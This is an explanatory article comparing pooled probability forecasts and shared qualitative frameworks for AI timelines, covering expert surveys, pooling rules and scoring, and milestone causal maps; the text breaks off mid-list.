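# Shared expert frameworks and pooled probability forecasts for AI timelines

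## Two ways of combining expert judgement about AI timelines

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. Many rely on expert judgement because there are no past cases of human-level machines to extrapolate from. Experts disagree, often by decades, so anyone using their judgement has to combine their views. One way is to ask each expert for probabilities or dates and pool the answers into a single distribution. The other is to combine their views in a shared qualitative account, such as a map of the steps towards advanced AI or a set of possible futures.

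In a hypothetical example, a researcher asks three experts, Anna, Ben and Clara, when AI will do most of the work that people can do from home on a computer. Each expert gives the probability that this will have happened by the end of each of four years, and the researcher averages their answers.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Ben | 10% | 30% | 50% | 75% |
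| Clara | 1% | 8% | 15% | 40% |
| Average | 17% | 36% | 50% | 70% |

The bottom row is a pooled probability curve, which reaches 50% in 2040. The researcher could instead have taken the year in which each expert reaches 50% (about 2032 for Anna, 2040 for Ben, some time after 2050 for Clara) and reported the middle one, which is also 2040. But if Clara decides that AI will never do this work, the middle date stays at 2040, while the averaged curve reaches 50% only in about 2044. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes another method, used by Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records. The team trims the extremes and takes the geometric mean of the odds. Without trimming, that mean gives 31% for 2035 in the office case instead of 36%.

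Now suppose the researcher asks the same people what has to happen first. Anna thinks AI systems mainly lack the ability to stay on one job for several days. Ben thinks they still have to learn each firm's own procedures. Clara thinks both depend on a system noticing its own mistakes, because otherwise a long job will go wrong halfway and the system will never retain a new procedure. After some argument they draw a map, with arrows from "notices its own mistakes" to the other two milestones, and from those two to "does most remote office work". The map has no dates on it. But if Anna believes that current systems already catch most of their errors and Clara doesn't, the map helps explain why the two are so far apart. It also gives all three something to watch for next year.

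### Pooled forecasts, shared frameworks and structured elicitation

The researcher's averaged curve is a *pooled forecast*, a single probability or distribution computed from many people's separate numerical forecasts. The map is a *shared framework*, a qualitative product based on several experts' judgements. A set of scenarios is another kind of shared framework. Each scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, usually without a probability.

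"Structured expert elicitation" is a more ambiguous term, because people use this sort of language for producing both shared frameworks and pooled forecasts. In risk analysis it usually produces numbers. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit et al., 2019) traces the numerical tradition back to Francis Galton, who showed in 1907 that the plain average of a crowd's guesses was more accurate than individual guesses. In 1961 Stone proposed the "opinion pool", a weighted average of whole probability distributions. Cooke later developed a method for setting the weights. It compares each expert's distributions with what researchers observed, gives more weight to experts who match well, and gives none to those who fall below a threshold.

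Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, use expert elicitation to build a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each milestone to those it is thought to enable. The experts first name milestones, then debate the arrows. The milestones on which many others depend become early warnings, or "canaries". Cremer and Whittlestone don't rule out numbers, but they suspect that on very broad questions numbers might add little and convey a false sense of certainty.

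Elicitation can produce either a shared framework or a pooled probability forecast. The term *structured elicitation* is best used for any procedure whose organisers decide in advance how to choose the experts, question them and combine their answers.

### What the forecasts are about

Anna, Ben and Clara may not have the same event in mind, and real forecasts have the same problem. The most common target in expert surveys is *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which different surveys define differently. AI Impacts, a research group that polls AI researchers, counts HLMI as reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (as quoted by Cremer and Whittlestone). An earlier poll by Müller and Bostrom, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used the same name for something much easier, a machine that matches or beats an ordinary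 person in most jobs, with no requirement that it be cheaper.

*Full automation of labour* is a second target in the AI Impacts surveys. It concerns occupations where HLMI concerns tasks, and it arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. One would expect the two dates to lie close together, since a machine that beats people at every task should beat them at every job made up of those tasks. Yet in the 2023 survey, as Sarma and colleagues report, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. They explain the later target as one that needs economic deployment as well as capability. That reading is doubtful, because the survey question was about what is feasible and not about what firms will adopt. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text, which the researchers then checked, and at one point it gives the AI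 Impacts survey Müller and Bostrom's easier version of HLMI.)

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's founding charter. *Transformative AI* is instead defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often make this measurable, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

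The difference matters because a capability, its use and its effects can arrive at different times. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the first system that has the capability (perhaps inside the company that built it), wide deployment, and the point when productivity or employment begins to shift. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI may well move faster, since firms can deliver software over the internet almost at once; ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. In the office case, if Anna is thinking of the first system in a laboratory and Clara of the day when most firms have one, part of their disagreement isn't about AI progress.

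### Reading and scoring a probability curve

The rows in the table are points on *cumulative probability curves*. For each year *t*, such a curve gives the probability that the event has happened by then. If *T* is the year in which it happens, the curve is *F(t) = P(T ≤ t)*, and Stone's opinion pool for three experts is

*F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + w₃F₃(t)*,

where the weights *w* add up to 1. With equal weights of one third, this is the average in the table. The curve can rise or stay level but never fall. The difference between two points is the probability that the event happens between them, so the pool gives 36% − 17% = 19% to the years 2031 to 2035. The median is the year in which the curve crosses 50%. A curve may also flatten out below 100%, if some of the experts think that the event might never happen.

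*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happens. Checking this takes many forecasts, since a single event can't show whether 20% was the right number. Forecasts also need to be *sharp*, which means that they concentrate their probability on few outcomes. Someone who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

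McAndrew and colleagues cite a result by Ranjan and Gneiting that a weighted average of distributions that are each well calibrated is too spread out, and therefore miscalibrated. Disagreement between the experts widens the pooled distribution. Statisticians have proposed several corrections, most of which reshape either the individual distributions or the pooled one.

The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, rewards both calibration and sharpness. For a yes-or-no event it is *(p − o)²*, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

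Suppose that AI does most remote office work by the end of 2035. Anna gave this 70%, so her Brier score is (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09. Ben's is 0.49 and Clara's is about 0.85. The pool, at 36%, scores (0.36 − 1)² ≈ 0.41, which is worse than Anna's score but better than the three experts' average of 0.48. If it doesn't happen, Clara does best with less than 0.01, and the pool's 0.13 again beats the average of 0.20. In both cases, the gap before rounding equals the variance of the three forecasts, about 0.066. For any group, the average forecast always gets a Brier score at least as good as the forecasters' average score. The best forecaster may still beat it, but nobody knew in advance whether that would be Anna or Clara.

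Forecasts of AI timelines are hard to score at all because HLMI can arrive only once, and perhaps decades from now. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. For now, anyone who wants to score forecasters has to use smaller questions that resolve sooner and hope that skill on those carries over to AI timelines.

### Three senses of validity

People who call an expert forecast "valid" can mean quite different things. The most obvious meaning is *accuracy against events*. A pooled forecast is valid in this sense if its probabilities score well once the outcomes are known. A causal graph has no probabilities to score, but it can still be wrong. For example, a graph that makes noticing one's own mistakes a prerequisite for week-long office jobs would be wrong if systems managed those jobs while still very bad at noticing their mistakes.

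The second sense is *measuring a stable belief*. A survey might be meant only to find out what AI researchers think, and it succeeds if they really hold the views it records. If Ben answers 2040 on Monday and 2060 on Thursday because the question was worded differently, the survey has not measured a stable belief, even if one of those dates turns out to be right. A map passes the equivalent test if the same people would draw roughly the same arrows again.

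Another criterion is *fitness for a decision*. Cremer and Whittlestone complain that timeline surveys show how much experts disagree but not why, or what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that an official given only a 20% probability has little idea whether anything she does would change it. They compare AI forecasts to military planning, where planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. By this criterion, a scenario can be useful even if it never happens.

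A product can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. Anna might hold the same view for years and be wrong throughout. Any comparison of pooled forecasts with shared frameworks therefore has to use all three senses. Judging by scores alone would rule out a shared framework whatever its content, while judging by usefulness alone could favour a vivid but false scenario.

### From Delphi to standing panels

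Both products have roots at RAND, which developed the Delphi technique in the late 1940s. In Delphi, experts answer anonymously in rounds and see the group's answers in between. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described its purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used it for questions up to fifty years ahead, with 82 respondents, just over half of them RAND staff or consultants. They converted each person's probabilities into the year by which an event had a 50% chance of happening, and reported the median and quartiles of those years. They also described the world in 1984 and in 2000 in short prose sketches based on the results, so the study produced both pooled forecasts and something close to a set of scenarios.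 Its automation panel considered a version of the office question, and the median date for automated office work and services that would displace part of the work force fell between 1974 and 1979. Sackman (1974), also at RAND, judged in *Delphi Assessment* that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

Polls about human-level AI itself began in 1972 with sixty-seven British and American computer scientists. According to AI Impacts (2015), they split roughly evenly between expecting it in 20 years, in 50 years and later still. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, knew of no other such survey for the next three decades. Müller and Bostrom's poll followed in 2012 and 2013, and the repeated AI Impacts surveys came after it. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same people over time through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which published its first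 results in November 2025. Qualitative work has also become more permanent. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, describe a Stanford project that began in 2014, with periodic expert reports planned for a hundred years. In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science set out five scenarios for AI in 2030. Researchers still use Delphi despite Sackman's verdict. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used it with 272 experts to decide which dangers from AI deserve attention first.

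## The case for pooled probability forecasts

People who favour pooled forecasts often argue that decisions about AI rest on guesses anyway. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, makes this argument in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about their methods. A government that speeds up or regulates a technology has guessed how large the harms and benefits will be, usually without writing the guess down. Grace would prefer a trustworthy quantitative model if one existed. Without one, she thinks the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever has to decide.

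Policymakers can use a stated probability to calculate whether a policy is worth its cost. Suppose a city could spend $25 million now on retraining office staff, which would save it $100 million if AI does most remote office work by 2035, and nothing otherwise. The scheme is worth its cost if the probability is above 25%. Anna, Ben and Clara's pool gave 36%, so the expected saving is $36 million and the city should go ahead. If the city used Clara's 8% alone, the expected saving would be only $8 million and it shouldn't. The city couldn't do this calculation with their map of milestones until somebody attached a probability to it.

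Numbers also make changes of mind visible. If Ben raises his probability from 30% to 45% over a year, anyone can see how far he has moved. If he goes from "possible" to "quite possible", his estimate may not have changed at all. After 2035, the researcher can also calculate a Brier score for 45%, but not for "quite possible".

Asking many people helps because part of each person's error is specific to that person. Anna may give too early a date because she answered the day after an impressive demonstration, and Clara too late a date because an AI system had deleted her files the day before. Averaging partly cancels such errors. If they were independent and equally large, the average of 100 answers would typically be off by a tenth as much as a single answer. Averaging does not reduce errors that everyone shares, however many people answer.

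### How AI Impacts chooses and questions researchers

AI Impacts selects experts by where they have published, not by reputation. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at one of five AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, around 20,000 people in all. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had covered only NeurIPS and ICML. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that people with strong views on the dangers of AI would have no special reason to take part. AI Impacts also announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15% of the people contacted took part, and 95% of the participants finished.

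Before the survey launched, test respondents took it while saying aloud what they thought each question meant. To keep the survey short, each participant received a random selection of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 of the 2,778 participants answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one about full automation of labour. For the HLMI question, participants had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so their dates are conditional on that assumption. Someone who expects a war to halt AI research for a decade should leave the war out of the answer.

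Half of the participants gave the probability that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years form). The other half gave the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities form). Both sets of answers are points on the same kind of curve, but the fixed-years form produces later dates. This is a framing effect, a difference in answers between logically equivalent wordings. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say in the preprint of the same paper that they don't know which form is more accurate, and they gave the two equal weight.

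### From three answers to one curve

Each participant has now supplied three points on a cumulative probability curve. To average the curves, AI Impacts needs a value for every year, so it fills in the rest by fitting a *gamma distribution* to each person's answers. This is a standard family of distributions for waiting times. Its density is

*f(t) = tᵏ⁻¹ exp(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θᵏ)*,

where *t* is the number of years from the survey, *k* sets the shape, *θ* stretches or compresses the time axis, and *Γ(k)* is a constant that makes the total probability 1. For each participant, a computer looks for the *k* and *θ* that make the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the fitted ones as small as possible.

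*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the survey data, lists the median answers in the 2023 fixed-probabilities form as a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. For someone who gave those answers, a gamma distribution with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17 years is a close fit, giving 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 88% after 50.

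A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't always match all three of a participant's answers. Adamczewski found one participant who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he replaced the gamma distributions with more flexible curves that match all three answers exactly, the pooled result hardly changed, so the poor fits seem to matter much more for individual participants than for the average.

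The last step is to average all the fitted curves at each year, which is Stone's opinion pool with equal weights. In the 2023 survey, the resulting HLMI curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Grace and colleagues draw it with a narrow confidence band, but they warn that the band is narrow because many people answered, not because the respondents agreed. Adamczewski looked at the individual curves and found that a quarter of the experts gave the automation of all tasks or all occupations by 2048 less than a 1% chance, while another quarter gave it more than 60%.

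### Results from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts has asked almost the same questions in every survey. The dates below are the years in which the pooled curve reaches 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2022 HLMI date first appeared as 2059 and moved by a year after small changes to the code and data cleaning. For the fourth survey, AI Impacts collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The 2042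 date reflects opinion at the end of 2024, before respondents had seen the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

The pooled forecast for HLMI fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away by the end of 2024. Most of the drop came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. AI Impacts also went from two publication venues to six in that time, so the new respondents might have had shorter timelines. Grace and colleagues checked this and found that participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, who made up 58% of the 2023 sample, had opinions very similar to those of the whole group. The change was also statistically significant among respondents who received the fixed-probabilities form (p = 0.0001).

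Some of the shift is visible without any curve fitting. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, gives a median answer of 100 years for a 50% chance of full automation of labour. In 2023 the median answer to that question was 70 years. This is strong evidence that AI researchers have changed their minds.

AI Impacts asked about 18 specific tasks in 2016 and again in the later surveys. By 2023, the expected dates for 15 of them had moved later, even though the expected date for HLMI had moved earlier. This is odd because HLMI, which can do every task, would have to be able to do those 15. The mismatch would be hard to notice if the surveys had not asked for dates for both HLMI and the individual tasks.

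Full automation of labour has also stayed more than fifty years behind HLMI in every survey. Because the two targets are so similar, Adamczewski thinks neither should be the headline alone, and he found that the earlier HLMI date had received far more publicity. He combines them into a single curve for 2023, using the median of the individual curves instead of their mean. It reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. He also recommends reporting two points on the curve, such as the years for 20% and 80%, because a 50% date alone hides how uncertain the experts are. He is only moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement, but the 2047 figure for HLMI is misleading as a summary of what the researchers said if it is the only one a reader knows.

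### A standing panel and an open website

The AI Impacts surveys compare one sample of researchers with the next. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) instead follows a standing group, whose members receive a new set of questions every month. *Introducing LEAP* presents the panel as a three-year project. Its first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), aims to describe what experts and the public believe about AI's future abilities, adoption and effects, and why they believe it.

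The panel is also broader than a list of conference authors. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. It also collected answers from 1,022 members of the public and 58 *superforecasters*, generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. As in the AI Impacts surveys, the experts disagree a great deal. Sarma and colleagues cite a LEAP question on whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the probability at 81% or higher, and a quarter put it at 30% or lower.

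The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP's AGI forecasts from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a system that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

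These conditions change what the dates mean. An expert who holds both median views gives AGI a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance by 2050, so their unconditional 50% date is some years later. The forecast is also about what the panel will agree on, which isn't quite the same as what will happen. (Similar wording led to a dispute over how LEAP had reported an earlier question about scenarios for 2030.) Surprisingly, the date is later than the AI Impacts survey's 2042, even though HLMI also covers physical work. The two studies asked different people different questions, so their dates shouldn't be plotted on the same trend line.

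LEAP also asks about much nearer events, which will give the panel a track record long before anyone can score its AGI dates. One question uses a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, in human working time. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a system would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster gave the same chance for 2028. LEAP also asked how long a task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

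Anyone can sign up to Metaculus, a public forecasting website, enter a forecast and change it at any time. Grace and colleagues report that its median date for AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median of October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for a less demanding "weakly general AI", from about 1,800.

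Metaculus forecasters can react to a new model the same afternoon, whereas AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its fourth survey. But Metaculus forecasters are self-selected, nobody can say whom they represent, and the median may move because different people are forecasting. If the LEAP median moves when the same members answer the same question, some of them must have changed their minds.

### Choosing a pooling rule

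AI Impacts averages probabilities, while Metaculus reports a median. The choice of method can matter as much as the forecasts. Suppose three other experts answer the office question for 2035 with probabilities of 5%, 20% and 60%. The mean is 28% and the median is 20%.

The *geometric mean of odds* averages the odds, *p / (1 − p)*, instead of the probabilities, *p*. The three odds are 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives 0.27, which converts to a probability of 0.27 / 1.27 = 21%. Some forecasters then *extremise* the result, pushing it away from 50% by raising the odds to a power greater than 1. With an exponent of 1.5, the odds fall to 0.14 and the probability to 12%.

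The right-hand column below shows what happens if the most sceptical expert says 0.5% instead of 5%.

| Rule | 5%, 20%, 60% | 0.5%, 20%, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 27% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 21% | 11% |
| The same, with exponent 1.5 | 12% | 4% |

The city with the retraining scheme needed a probability above 25% to go ahead. With the same experts, it would go ahead if it used the mean but not if it used any of the other rules.

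The mean is the right choice for someone who believes that one of the three experts has the correct view but has no idea which. Each expert then has a one-in-three chance of being correct, so the overall probability is a third of 5% plus a third of 20% plus a third of 60%, or about 28%. The mean also limits how far one expert can lower the forecast with a very low estimate. If the lowest estimate dropped from 5% to 0.5%, that expert would consider the event ten times less likely, but the mean would fall only to about 27%.

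A median makes sense when some of the answers may be careless or wild, as some in the AI Impacts data clearly are. In the fixed-probabilities form of 2023, the median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, while the mean was about 457,000 years, which is too large to be usable. Adamczewski chose the median because taking the median probability in each year produces the same curve as taking the median year for each probability, but he is very unsure that it is better than the mean. On the survey data, the median gives later dates than the mean at the low end of the curve and earlier dates at the high end, so the pooled forecast looks more confident.

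The geometric mean of odds suits forecasters who choose their extreme probabilities with care. If the sceptic has grounds for 0.5% rather than 5%, the pooled forecast should move, and under this rule it does. But the rule also gives a lot of weight to answers from people who type 0.5% when they only mean "very unlikely", and a single answer of 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%. Adamczewski couldn't apply the rule to the AI Impacts data because in nearly every year many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100%.

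He did try it after capping the most extreme values, much as Samotsvety trims them. With caps at about 10% and 90%, the result roughly matched the ordinary mean, so the mean in effect treats an expert who says 1% much like one who says 10%. He finds that excessive, since the survey asks people for the years in which their probability would reach 10% and 90%.

Whether extremising improves a pooled forecast depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Suppose three people start from even odds, and each learns a different, independent fact that divides the odds by four. Each then forecasts 20%. Someone who knew all three facts would divide the odds by 64 and forecast 1.5%, but the mean, median and geometric mean of the three forecasts are all 20%. Extremising the pooled forecast by raising its odds to the power of 3 gives the correct 1.5%. If all three people had learned the same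 fact, 20% would already be right and extremising would make the forecast worse.

AI researchers are probably closer to the second case, since they read many of the same papers and use many of the same systems. This supports a modest exponent at most. The exponent also can't be estimated from past arrivals of HLMI, because there have been none.

Extremising doesn't change the year in which a pooled timeline forecast reaches 50%, because odds of 1 stay at 1 whatever the exponent. It only makes the curve steeper. With an exponent of 1.5, the pool of Anna, Ben and Clara would fall from 17% to 8% for 2030, stay at 50% for 2040 and rise from 70% to 78% for 2050. This could correct the excess spread that McAndrew and colleagues describe in averages of well-calibrated forecasts. But if the individual experts are overconfident, the extra spread is useful and removing it would be a mistake.

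### Experts on AI who aren't trained forecasters

A common objection to the surveys is that publishing a paper on machine learning doesn't make anyone good at predicting the 2040s. Grace and colleagues concede much of this. Their participants are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and specialists in other fields have often forecast badly. On many questions the answers differ so widely that few can be close to the truth. Framing also affects the answers, and a group that gives different dates for two forms of the same question can't be accurate on both.

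Their defence of the surveys is limited. They say the average of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate even when most of the individual predictions are poor, and that researchers know the technology and have watched it develop. They want readers to use the surveys with other evidence, such as trends in AI performance, economic models and the judgements of professional forecasters. In the FAQ, Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and says they are often a better reason for urgent further analysis than for acting on the exact numbers.

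Familiarity with AI research is a weaker qualification for forecasting than it sounds. Only 7.6% of the 2023 participants said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI will arrive. Grace and colleagues reasonably cite this figure as evidence that people with an agenda didn't dominate the sample, but it also means that most of the forecasts came from people who hadn't studied the question. They may understand current systems' abilities well but have given little thought to the next twenty years.

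LEAP provides a more direct test because its superforecasters have a forecasting record. Their median year for AGI was only three years earlier than the experts', under the same definition and condition. On the METR question they were two years earlier, and the two groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 were almost identical. The gap would probably be larger if a lack of forecasting skill were badly distorting the experts' dates. Both groups could still be wrong in the same way, and a good record on questions that resolve within a few years may not carry over to forecasts for 2050.

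Replacing the experts with a formal model doesn't remove the need for judgement either, because somebody still has to decide which model to believe. Grace and colleagues list median dates from several models of when human-level or transformative AI will arrive. One that starts from comparisons with biological brains gives 2052, and one that assumes scientists will have to emulate a whole brain gives 2064. Others give dates after 2100, and a model of how often researchers have the necessary insights gives a date after the year 3000.

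## The case for shared qualitative frameworks

An official who reads only that the pooled forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042 can't tell why some researchers expect it much earlier and others much later. They may disagree about robots, memory or how long investors will keep paying for larger systems. She also doesn't know which developments next year would show which group is closer to the truth. This is Cremer and Whittlestone's main objection to timeline surveys, and it would apply even if the dates were reliable.

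The objection applies to surveys that collect only dates. LEAP is also designed to find out why its panellists believe what they do. But several hundred separate explanations are hard to use until somebody works out how they fit together, and a shared framework is an attempt to do that.

Cremer and Whittlestone see the opposite weakness in projects that track AI's performance on many tests. These projects show this year's progress in detail but give no systematic guidance on which results matter most for powerful future systems. A map of milestones could connect current progress to those systems by showing which of today's advances might enable many others.

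This only works if abilities tend to develop in sequence. As evidence, Cremer and Whittlestone mention a theory that early humans needed a kind of musical protolanguage before they could develop grammar. In AI, they point to multi-layered networks and the standard method of training them, which arguably led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. Both examples come from hindsight, though. Being able to link better networks to better translation now doesn't show that a panel of experts could have done so beforehand.

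### Asking experts about what they know

The method starts with a list of milestones. Cremer and Whittlestone would ask a machine learning researcher about the limitations of the methods she uses every day, rather than the steps towards HLMI, which she hasn't been trained to identify. They would ask a psychologist which human abilities machines still lack, and someone who studies animal minds could say in what order such abilities usually develop. The organisers then rewrite each limitation as a milestone, so that "forgets what it learned last week" becomes "remembers what it learned last week".

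This is an advantage over the timeline surveys, in which few participants had thought extensively about the question. But experts who can identify what machines lack may not know which of those abilities machines need. A psychologist may be right that machines have no sense of smell, for example, but an AI system could still do most office work without one. Anyone who treats a limitation as a milestone is making a prediction that the psychologist didn't make.

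Cremer and Whittlestone also sketch how the method might work for a narrower question, the use of AI to manipulate voters. The organisers would first interview people who run online influence campaigns, because they know what limits these campaigns. The interviewees might say that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. The organisers would then bring in specialists in language technology, child language and evolution to break down the goal of "more convincing bots" into milestones.

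Interviews let the organisers fit the questions to each person, but they take a lot of time. Cremer and Whittlestone therefore suggest interviewing a small group first, then surveying a much larger group to check which of the milestones it accepts.

### Drawing and merging the graphs

Next, experts draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from one milestone to another means at least that progress on the first makes further progress on the second possible. The organisers can also choose a stricter meaning, for example that nobody can reach the second without the first.

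The experts may each draw a graph alone and then merge their graphs in a discussion led by a mediator, or they may draw one together from the start. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), an earlier version of Cremer and Whittlestone's proposal, combines the two. Small groups, each with as many kinds of expertise as possible, draw their own graphs. The organisers begin the final graph with what these all share, the experts discuss the remaining disagreements, and a vote settles any they can't resolve.

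The last step is to pick out the canaries. A milestone can qualify because it has many more outgoing arrows than the others, or because it is a bottleneck, the only way to reach something important. No fixed number of arrows makes a milestone a canary, so the experts and organisers must use their judgement.

### A map with five milestones

Suppose the researcher adds a fifth milestone, remembering earlier jobs, to Anna, Ben and Clara's map of remote office work. Each expert then says separately which arrows belong on the new map, and the researcher keeps those with at least two votes. In the table, "long jobs" means staying on one job for several days, and "procedures" means learning each firm's procedures.

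| Possible arrow | Anna | Ben | Clara | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing mistakes → long jobs | Yes | No | Yes | Keep |
| Noticing mistakes → procedures | No | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Remembering earlier jobs → procedures | Yes | Yes | No | Keep |
| Remembering earlier jobs → long jobs | No | Yes | No | Drop |
| Long jobs → office work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Procedures → office work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep |

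Noticing mistakes is the canary because it has two outgoing arrows, while long jobs, procedures and remembering earlier jobs have one each. If a new system is good at catching its own errors, all three experts should expect progress on long jobs, procedures or both to follow.

The map may also contain a bottleneck. Suppose the three agree that managers could work around a system's weakness at long jobs by splitting them into short ones, but that no system could do most office work without learning how each firm does things. Learning procedures is then a bottleneck, so it counts as a canary even though it has only one outgoing arrow. It gives a later warning than noticing mistakes does, because only office work comes after it.

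The result depends on very few votes. If Anna agrees with Ben that a system needs to remember earlier jobs to manage long ones, remembering gets a second outgoing arrow and becomes a canary too. If Ben instead changes his mind about the arrow from noticing mistakes to procedures, noticing mistakes drops to one arrow and is no longer a canary. On a larger map, a single vote would usually matter less, but the experts could also be wrong about many more arrows.

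Experts can add numbers to such a map without putting dates on it. In a *fuzzy cognitive map*, which Cremer and Whittlestone recommend as an option, each milestone has a value between 0 and 1 for how far AI has achieved it, and each arrow can have a weight. In a simple version, the value of milestone *j* is

*xⱼ = min(1, Σ wᵢⱼxᵢ)*,

where the sum runs over all milestones *i* with an arrow to *j*, and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of that arrow. Suppose noticing mistakes stands at 0.8 and remembering earlier jobs at 0.5, and their arrows to procedures have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Procedures then stands at 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68. If systems became perfect at noticing mistakes, it would rise to 0.80. These values are degrees of achievement, not probabilities, and 0.68 doesn't mean a 68% chance of anything.

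### The trial on high-level machine intelligence

Cremer and Whittlestone tried parts of their method on HLMI. For the milestones they used 25 interviews from Cremer's study *Deep Limitations?* (2021), which examines why experts disagree about deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies most modern AI. Fourteen of the interviewees worked in machine learning or other areas of computer science, and most of the others came from fields such as philosophy, psychology and neuroscience. The opening questions included what deep learning would never do, and whether the interviewee saw limitations that others seemed not to notice. Each interviewee then named the biggest limitations between deep learning and HLMI.

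HLMI here means a system that performs like an average adult on the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks, a much lower bar than the AI Impacts surveys use. Confusingly, a footnote in the 2020 paper explains the same definition as the ability to do every task better than human workers.

The interviews produced 34 milestones. Some are specific, such as *object permanence*, the ability to represent an object as still existing when it is out of sight. Others are very broad, such as common sense and conscious perception. Cremer and Whittlestone kept the interviewees' own terms and warn that several milestones may be the same thing under different names.

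They then drew the map themselves. One of their examples is *flexible memory*, the ability to store knowledge in a form that a system can retrieve and update when it learns something new. An arrow leads to it from compact representations, because a system can't store everything it sees in full detail. Five arrows lead out of it:

- to reinterpreting old data, since the system has to find and change what it stored earlier;
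- to learning from changing data and to continual learning, since both require it to revise its knowledge as new data comes in;
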